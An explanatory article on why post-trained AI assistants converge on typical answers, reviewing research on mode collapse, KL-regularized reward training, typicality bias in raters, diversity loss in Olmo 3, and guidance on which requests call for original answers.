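# When an AI assistant should deliberately give less likely answers

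## Three meanings of a "less likely" answer

People usually want an AI assistant to give the answer it has the most reason to think is correct, and to be candid about its doubts. But someone who asks for a bedtime story, a name for a café or a fresh idea for a talk may get more from an answer the assistant would rarely give by default. Developers want assistants to give such answers without becoming less reliable on questions of fact.

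A *typical answer* is one that a model is highly likely to give to a request. An *atypical answer* is one that the model would seldom give by default, whether or not it is true or good. Calling an answer "unlikely" can mean either that the model is unlikely to give it or that it is unlikely to be true, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model, the program behind an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response *y*, made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

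*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Long responses therefore have tiny probabilities, even when they are sensible. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about two in ten billion. The *response distribution* is the set of probabilities of all the responses the model could give to one request. *Temperature* is a setting that flattens (when high) or sharpens (when low) the probabilities a model samples from.

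Training has two broad parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which yields a base model. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes three common stages of post-training: fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, training on ranked answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct outputs.

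Post-training changes what the probabilities mean. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text will write "heads" about as often as people write it in such passages, which may have little to do with the coin's bias. A model that predicts the toss as accurately as possible should answer "heads" every time. Only a model that reports the odds should give the figure 60%.

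### Text, truth and popularity

"Likely" can mean three things. An answer is *probable as text* if the model assigns a high probability to that exact string. It is *probably true* if the evidence supports it. It is *common* if a large share of people, or of model responses, give it in any wording.

An answer can be likely in one of these senses and unlikely in another. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also cite survey figures suggesting that roughly one in ten American adults thinks the Earth is flat. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to public opinion would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten.

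The probability of a string differs from how common an answer is, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer, so the answer's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) note that a wording of a correct answer can also get a lower probability just because it is awkward.

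A model is *calibrated* when its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues measured implied confidence by sampling many responses to a question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, models were no longer well calibrated.

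Wagner and Abend would not call that a defect. They think a model whose job is to answer correctly should consistently give its best guess, even when it is unsure, and that anyone who wants to know its confidence should ask for a stated probability. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too. Either way, if an assistant gives the same answer nineteen times out of twenty, that does not mean the answer has a 95% chance of being right.

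### Three requests

"What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, Canberra, and a competent assistant gives it nearly every time. But *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* mentions that many people will confidently name Sydney, and Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports an experiment in which most people wrongly thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania. Popular errors like these end up in training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training text.

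Many people think Australia's capital is Sydney, which is false. The answer "Canberra, though plenty of people would bet on Sydney" is true but improbable as text, because there are so many other ways to put it. An assistant can vary the wording of this answer freely, but naming a different city would make it false.

"Name a Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty right answers. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) lists 21, including Puerto Rico, a US territory. It also gives the volume of digital text for some of them: 48.8 billion tokens for Spain, 12.8 billion for Argentina, 10.8 billion for Mexico and 2.9 billion for Peru. Mexico has more than twice Spain's population, so the amount of text doesn't closely track the number of Spanish speakers. These figures don't measure how often a model names each country,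 but if models tend to name countries with more text, Spain will be a typical answer and Equatorial Guinea an atypical one.

Equatorial Guinea is still as correct an answer as Spain. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, however many of them are correct. A model that named twenty correct countries equally often would give each a probability of 5%. Reading that 5% as the model's confidence that the answer is right would be badly misleading, which is why the sampling measure of calibration suits questions with a single right answer. Atypical answers are safe here only when they are among the correct ones, since Brazil is also an atypical answer but is wrong.

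The third request is "Write a metaphor about time". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put it to 15 models, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors.) There were also many rarer comparisons, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers. Researchers call it mode collapse when responses cluster like this even though many others would be acceptable.

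An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), described the answers to a nearly identical prompt as two clusters, river and weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses that the *Hivemind* team supplied and found the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so "one dominant answer and many rare ones" is the better description. People have also used the river metaphor since Heraclitus. Without a matched set of human answers, nobody can yet say whether models' answers to this prompt are less varied than people's.

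For one of their experiments, Fortier and colleagues wanted deliberately implausible metaphors, one of which begins "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". This is a less typical answer than "time is a river", but both are literally false. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time wants a comparison that brings out something about it, and judges the result by whether it is apt, clear or memorable. A model that chooses the sandwich over the river may confuse some readers, but its answer is no less true.

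### How well text probability tracks correctness

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how closely the probability of a response correlates with its correctness on questions that have right answers. They ran open models of up to about eight billion parameters, small by current standards, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction following. They compared eight decoding methods, which are rules for choosing tokens or whole responses based on the model's probabilities.

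The result depends on what one compares. Across questions in the same benchmark, likelier answers were usually right more often. This link was close to perfect for one model on a set of 500 mathematics problems and weaker elsewhere. For base models on the instruction-following test, likelier answers were right less often. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2025) reports a compatible pattern for 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. Their probabilities were miscalibrated, but the models that did well on the task still tended to give wrong answers lower probabilities.

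The link largely disappeared among repeated answers to the *same* question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses per question and found correlations scattered evenly around zero, except on the mathematics problems. Adjusting a decoding method to produce likelier responses did not reliably produce more correct ones, and no method consistently beat ordinary sampling at low temperature. Zenn and Geiping are somewhat more positive in the conference abstract of the same work. They say that methods which gently favour likely whole responses often gain in both probability and correctness, while methods that search for the single likeliest response often gain probability and lose correctness.

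A plausible explanation is that differences in probability between questions partly reflect how easy each question is for the model, whereas much of the variation within one question comes from phrasing. It therefore helps to count together responses that give the same answer in different words. When Zenn and Geiping let sampled responses vote on the final answer, a plain majority vote did better than one that weighted each response by its probability. For a factual question, unusual wording is therefore only weak evidence of error, and low agreement among the samples is a better reason to doubt an answer.

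Sometimes the right answer is improbable text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes tests in which two models of the time decoded sentences written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. When the correct output was an odd sentence that closely resembled an ordinary one, the models more often produced the ordinary one. Current models are far more capable, but the tests show how a tendency towards typical text can make a model less accurate.

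### Why good prose is not the most probable text

Even when nobody wants anything unusual, the most probable text is rarely the best. In machine translation, a model's single most likely output is often the empty string. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) helps explain this with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about eleven million times likelier than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails and only one with all heads, so a run of 100 heads would be very surprising.

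*On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) turns this intuition into the *expected-information hypothesis*. The information in a text *y* is the negative logarithm of its probability, *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*), so less probable text carries more information. The entropy, *H*, is the average information over all texts, weighted by their probability. The hypothesis is that text people perceive as human-like has information within a small interval around *H*. Text is hard to process when its information is far above this interval and dull when it is far below.

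They tested the idea in English with two early models, GPT-2 for stories and BART for news summaries. Crowd workers rated more than 3,000 texts from different decoding methods. The information content of the human originals and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories were too predictable and carried much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings on average.

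Those models had not gone through the post-training that produces today's assistants. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) raises the question of whether the relation still holds after post-training, since developers tune assistants to produce only text that a scoring model rates highly. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) fed professionally written short stories to 28 models a sentence at a time, and compared how unlikely the writer's next sentence was under each model with how unlikely the model's own continuation was. The writers' sentences carried roughly two to four times as much information, and the gap was wider in post-trained models than in their base versions. A model's own samples are naturally more likely under that model, but the gap remained on measures designed to cancel this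 advantage.

This can be consistent with the 2022 result, which placed good human text near the model's entropy, because the hypothesis concerns the entropy of human language. A model's entropy can stand in for that only while the model closely imitates human language, as GPT-2 apparently did when freshly tuned on a collection of stories. Sui's results suggest that current assistants' writing has become narrower and more predictable than literary fiction.

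### Originality, diversity and randomness

*Originality* is how far a single response departs from the usual ones while still meeting the request. *Diversity* is how much several responses to the same request differ in ways a user would care about. Suppose users ask a model for a metaphor about time. If it always answers that time is a sandwich, each answer is original compared with what other models write, but the answers have no diversity. If it rotates evenly among a river, a thief, a weaver and a candle, its answers are fairly diverse but not original.

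Measured diversity also depends on which responses are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an effective number of comparisons, which equals 3 when three comparisons are equally common and falls towards 1 as one of them becomes dominant. It was 6.23 across all the comparisons that the 15 models offered, but only 1.86 across the 617 responses that gave a single comparison. Much of the apparent variety came from a few models that listed several options.

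Randomness guarantees neither property. Strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary are extremely improbable as text and all different from each other, but they don't form a metaphor about time. Sui found that ratings of writing quality rose with uncertainty and then levelled off at the extremes, which fits the idea that surprise helps only while the text still makes sense. Random choice is more useful once the request has limited the possible answers. An assistant that picked a Spanish-speaking country at random would give different users different correct answers without needing any originality.

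## Why trained assistants converge on typical answers

Base models usually give more varied answers than the assistants built from them, so researchers look for the causes of mode collapse mainly in post-training. They have proposed four causes. The people who rate answers may prefer familiar text. The example answers that developers train on may be too alike. The objective used in reward training may itself narrow the range of a model's answers, whatever raters prefer. And developers may be training uncertainty out of their models to reduce *hallucination*, in which a model presents a fluent false statement as fact.

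### The optimum of reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same request, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model* that scores answers. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly on average. An assistant that always gave the single top-scoring answer would meet this objective perfectly, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* criticises plain reward training for this "distribution collapse". To guard against it, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before reward training.

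Write *q*(*y*) for the probability that the reference model gives an answer, and *p*(*y*) for the assistant's probability. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

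Now define a distribution *p*ₒₚₜ(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of *p*ₒₚₜ gives

*J* = β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *p*ₒₚₜ(*y*)]

*Z* does not depend on *p*, and the remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative. *J* is therefore largest when *p* equals *p*ₒₚₜ. The ideal assistant's probabilities are those of the reference model, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits the assistant directly to the ranked pairs without a reward model, has the same optimum.

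For any two answers *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels out:

*p*ₒₚₜ(*a*) / *p*ₒₚₜ(*b*) = [*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*)] × exp[(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β]

If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative chances don't change. Reward training would then shift the odds toward the more typical of two equally good café names only if the reward itself depends on how typical they are.

### How a preference for the familiar sharpens the odds

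Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that it does. They call the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text *typicality bias*, and they split the reward into two parts:

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *q*(*y*)

Here *u*(*y*) is how useful the answer really is, and log *q*(*y*) stands in for how typical it is, since a model that has learned to predict a vast body of text gives familiar text a high probability. The weight α says how much typicality matters to the raters. (The full version has a noise term as well, but it is the same for every answer to a request and cancels out.)

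Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces a factor exp(α log *q*(*y*) / β), which is just *q*(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains one *q*(*y*), so

*p*ₒₚₜ(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*y*)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same and drops out, leaving *q*(*y*)^(1 + α/β). Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

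Suppose a reference model suggests three café names with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters think the names are equally good but lean towards the more familiar ones. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely name goes from being 2.5 times as likely as the least likely one to nearly 16 times as likely, and the chance that two customers get the same name rises from 38% to 64%.

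The effect is like permanently lowering the sampling temperature, but over whole answers rather than individual tokens. It is strongest when many answers are equally good, as with jokes, names and stories. When one answer is clearly more useful than the rest, that difference can outweigh the difference in typicality.

### Evidence that raters prefer familiar text

Psychologists have long known of tendencies that would bias people toward typical text. People come to like things through mere exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. *Verbalized Sampling* looks for this bias in HelpSteer, a training dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, to test whether the answer to which a base model assigns the higher average log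 probability per token also got the higher helpfulness rating.

More typical answers tended to win. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM-4.5 did. An answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below its average to one above. The estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically.

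They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred. Across five base models, this happened in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 rated the answers in one dataset, UltraFeedback, where agreement was 57.5% to 60.2%, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

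This evidence could also be explained by raters rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and base models may well assign higher probability to clear, fluent prose. The comparison across four datasets is weaker still, because it did not match the answers for correctness.

One also cannot put the estimates of α straight into the exponent, because the derivation uses the log probability of a whole answer, while the HelpSteer analysis used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The exponent would then be about 1.06 with β at 0.1, which hardly sharpens the distribution, and 6.7 with β at 0.001. These numbers are only illustrative, since reward scales differ between systems. The data are good evidence that typicality bias exists, but they do not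 show how much of the observed collapse it causes.

### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective itself causes this convergence. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, but the reward model scores one 0.1 higher. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the optimal policy is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer. Reward models are imperfect, and a gap of 0.1 between two café names could easily be noise, but the optimal assistant would still give the higher-scoring name practically every time.

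When rewards are exactly equal, training preserves existing differences in how likely the answers are. Developers often give every correct solution to a maths problem a reward of 1. If one correct method was fifteen times rarer than another before training, it is still fifteen times rarer at the optimum, even if developers weaken the penalty for departing from the original model.

The objective does not always favour typical answers, though. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a common answer with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one, about a seventh as likely, with a reward of 1. The optimal assistant gives the common answer more often if β is above roughly 0.13, and the rarer one more often if β is below that. The objective can therefore explain why answers become concentrated, but something like typicality bias is needed to explain why they concentrate on familiar answers.

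*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer possible under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum. The proof is sound, but no user will ever see an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately says that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

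All of this describes an optimum that real training may never reach. Researchers have to measure models before and after each training stage to learn where variety disappears in practice.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and intermediate versions. Each version they compared has about seven billion parameters. All 13 come from one base model but belong to three training lines.

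The Think line produces models that reason at length before answering. Its training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million example answers written by just two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line, which answers directly, goes through the same three stages with broader data from several sources, but its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The RL-Zero line skips fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

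The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance in meaning between the answers, using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

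| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate two teacher models, and direct preference optimization (DPO) removed little more. Training the Instruct model on broader examples restored some of the variety Think had lost, a median of 40% across tasks. DPO then removed much of what had been restored, so the two models ended up with almost equally little variety.

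After post-training, the models' answers varied less in meaning, but their wording varied as much as before or more. Someone who compares a few answers may therefore notice the different phrasing and miss that the content is the same.

In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories per prompt were as diverse as about 6.9 entirely different ones. After full post-training, in either line, the stories were as diverse as about 2.6, yet they beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero's stories were almost as diverse as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons, so they were no better. Full post-training evidently made the stories better but more alike. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, judged the comparisons, and if such judges also favor typical text, the 97% overstates the improvement. But base models often ramble or ignore the prompt, so a preference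 for typical text is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers are varied too. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity among correct answers only, to see how much of the decline remained. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of it did, so most of the loss was a real narrowing of acceptable answers. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics. It was 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, where post-training had mostly removed errors. (A measure designed for code suggested that the Think model's correct programs were nonetheless built very much alike.)

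Uniform answers also make repeated sampling less useful. On school-level maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its answers barely differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, this voting lowered every model's accuracy. The models had converged on the misconceptions, so agreement among their samples on this test didn't indicate that an answer was true.

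To test whether reasoning before answering caused the collapse, the researchers made the Think models answer without it. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the checkable tasks, but diversity recovered only slightly, and only in stories. They conclude that no change made at the time of use can fix the collapse by itself. That goes further than their experiment, which tried only one such change. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the lost diversity by prompting a model for several answers and their probabilities.

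### Narrow examples, narrow models

Fine-tuning on examples doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured diversity by the chance that two answers to a prompt are the same, which rose from 38% to 64% in the café example. They prove that this chance differs between a model and its target data by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, so a model that imitates its data closely enough must also match the data's diversity.

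The researchers then fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did, by the median. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, measured by the similarity between pairs of programs, and fine-tuning also moved these models towards the human level.

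If fine-tuning reproduces the diversity of its examples, a model trained on 2.3 million examples from two teachers will give answers about as varied as those two teachers give. This fits the steep drop in diversity in the Think line.

Training on one-sided examples can also affect answers well beyond the examples' subject. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three models to choose one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, in two-option questions about everyday decisions. With supervised fine-tuning, the models picked that side on nearly all unseen questions long before they had gone through the training examples once. The preference carried over to new areas of life and to answers in the models' own words. Reward training and DPO had similar effects, which grew with more training or a weaker penalty.

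The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to. Usually this was because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and seldom because they refused. Some extra training in distinguishing the two views restored much of the ability and left the models' default preference largely in place. A model's default answers are thus partly separate from the answers it can give on request, though heavy one-sided training can damage both. Commercial assistants are trained on many goals at once, so the damage to them may be milder.

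### Lighthouse keepers and twilight

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current small models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using five plain prompts such as "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51%, a keeper in 48% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The names Mara and Elara were also common, as were clockmakers and librarians. Anthropic's model titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

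The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories, about 900 times as often. Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data for the source. The name was rare in the pretraining text and more frequent in the fiction used for post-training, at 52.7 per million, but that is still far below the rate in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of these words rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

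The lighthouse keeper does appear in the training text, but his frequency there cannot explain his popularity. Sharpening might explain it, because it can turn a small lead over many alternatives into a large one. If a model writes one kind of story 3% of the time and 97 other kinds 1% of the time each, and we treat each kind as a single answer, raising these probabilities to the third power and rescaling them to total 100% gives the most common kind a 22% share. The fourth power gives it 46%. Typicality bias would then amplify whatever the partly trained model already produces most often, which need not be what is common in novels.

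Hamilton and Mimno did not test this idea. They suspect that later training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many post-training stories, which leaves harmless subjects such as lighthouses. Their counts can't settle the matter because they covered only the winning answers in the preference data. Lighthouse stories may have beaten their rivals, or they may have been common among both winning and losing answers.

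Language models also repeat stock words and phrases in poetry. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 openly available models write about 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to particular model families. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model did so in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

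Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, even when Matthews and Hamilton counted only rhymes at most two lines apart, but the models rarely used most of those words. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. Some of that difference may come from the sizes of the collections, because a bigger sample picks up many more pairs that occur only once or twice, which inflates the share of the top 1%.

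Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy, meaning that they have abilities they don't use. The evidence supports this for vocabulary and rhyme, but less clearly for good poetry, because Matthews and Hamilton did not judge quality and some of the rare words were mistakes, such as "unrelentless". A word that appears once in 70,000 poems may also be hard to get on request.

### Training against uncertainty

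Sui compared models with professional writers and found that the writers' sentences were two to four times as surprising to models as the models' own. Sui attributes this to developers deliberately pushing models away from uncertain output to make them factual, and argues that this hurts fiction because good stories depend on ambiguity and surprise.

The gap in information between human sentences and a model's own widened after post-training in most model families. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, human sentences carried 2.2 times as much information as the model's before post-training and 3.9 times as much afterwards. The ratio hardly changed for Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B. It was already above 2 in every base model, so the gap exists even without post-training.

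The basic ratio was about the same for creative writing, essays and news, and the gap was about a quarter wider for creative writing only on a measure of how far the preceding text determines what follows. This suggests that models stick too closely to the obvious course of a story. Sui also found correlations of only roughly 0.1 between surprise and quality, as scored by a model trained on expert judgements of writing, so surprise predicts very little about the quality of any given passage.

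Sui did not vary the amount of training for factual accuracy, so the proposed cause remains a conjecture. The RL-Zero models offer a partial check. Several learned from rewards for correct mathematics or working code, which directly penalise wrong answers, yet the RL-Zero line still kept 93% of its variety. However, these models were much weaker than the full assistants, solving 50% to 61% of the school-level maths problems, so heavier training of the same kind might have reduced their variety further.

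### How far the explanations reach

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) provides limited evidence against the premise that post-training narrows creative work. The study compared the variation in 100,000 stories generated by four models with that of ten human stories per prompt. No model matched the human pattern well, and the two assistants (Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) came at least as close as the two base models (GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2B). Because the study compares unrelated models rather than the same model before and after post-training, the Olmo 3 results are better evidence on this question.

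Those results limit how much raters' taste can explain, because Think lost most of its variety before anyone ranked an answer. But the two teachers had also gone through post-training, so their example answers may have passed on a typicality bias from that training.

The evidence for the theory of the objective is mixed. The theory predicts the greatest pressure to collapse when the reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, as in the Think and Instruct lines. Yet average diversity in that stage rose by four points in one line and fell by five in the other. The predicted effect was strong only on individual tasks. On the school-level maths problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in this stage, as the reward concentrated its answers on the dominant correct method.

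Training data is the cause with the most direct support, since controlled experiments show that varied examples make a model more varied and one-sided examples make it one-sided. In Olmo 3, however, data seems to have affected when variety disappeared more than how much disappeared. The Think and Instruct versions learned from quite different examples but finished within four points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that changing how much variety remains will also require changing the training objective. They did not train otherwise identical models on different data. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on preference pairs with the typicality bias removed, which would test their theory most directly.

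## Which requests call for an unusual answer

Giving the typical answer does no harm when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but it is a problem when someone wants an original name for a café. An assistant has to judge from the wording and context which kind of request it has received. If it misjudges, it can give a dull answer to someone who wanted something original, or an unusual one to someone who needed the facts.

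### OpenAI's guideline on creativity

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a guideline headed "Be creative". It applies "where appropriate", for example in brainstorming, problem-solving, entertainment and artistic collaboration. Depending on the context, the assistant should take some risks, "not always going for the safest or most predictable option". But creativity must not come at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness.

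In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about real estate in Las Vegas. A good reply offers three names, including "The House Always Wins", with a one-line explanation of each and a question about whether any of them appeal. A bad reply offers "vegas living" and "homes in vegas", which OpenAI labels common or clichéd. The good names are riskier because a pun can fall flat, but they are no less true, since a podcast name isn't a factual claim. Offering three also reduces the risk, because a user who dislikes one can consider the other two.

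The guideline has the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone can override it. The rule against factual errors ranks higher, and only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override it. If wit and accuracy conflict and the user hasn't said which matters more, the assistant should choose accuracy. OpenAI applies the rule strictly, counting it as a minor fault if a reply about the capital of Australia begins with Sydney and then corrects itself to Canberra.

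This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI has updated the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize both updates and mention no change to the creativity guideline, though both also included small edits that the notes don't list.

It is hard to say how well models follow "Be creative". In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. On the part that contains "Be creative", GPT-5 Thinking's own responses complied almost 30 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o's. But that part also covers factual accuracy, formatting and overstepping instructions, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate score for creativity.

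### Eight kinds of request

The words "where appropriate" leave most of the decision to the model. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed guidance, sorting requests into eight categories by what could make two good responses meaningfully different to a user.

| Kind of request | Example | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Only the wording |
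| Several right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided dice | Which option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution and the method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Which facts and perspectives |
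| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Tone, genre, theme, structure and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or suggestion |

The categories run roughly from most to least checkable. Answers in the first four are right or wrong, answers to open problems and encyclopedia questions are partly checkable, and requests in the last two have no correct answer.

The categories also separate the parts of a response that may vary from those that must not. A model asked to find *x* when 2⁸ = 4ˣ can rewrite 4 as 2² and compare exponents, or it can take logarithms of both sides, but *x* has to be 4 either way.

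Encyclopedia questions are harder, because a model that varies its choice of facts can still drift away from the question. One question is whether any major country has brought back the death penalty after prohibiting it. One GPT-4o response cites Pakistan, which suspended executions in 2008 and resumed them in 2014. Another cites the United States, where executions resumed after the Supreme Court's rulings of the 1970s. Pakistan had only paused executions, so the first response doesn't quite answer the question.

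Jain and colleagues then tested whether their categories match people's sense of a meaningful difference. They had 22 professional data labellers each judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half relied on their own sense of what a user would notice, and the other half saw the definition for the relevant category. The pairs came from seven categories and left out maths problems, because several labellers did not know enough mathematics to judge them.

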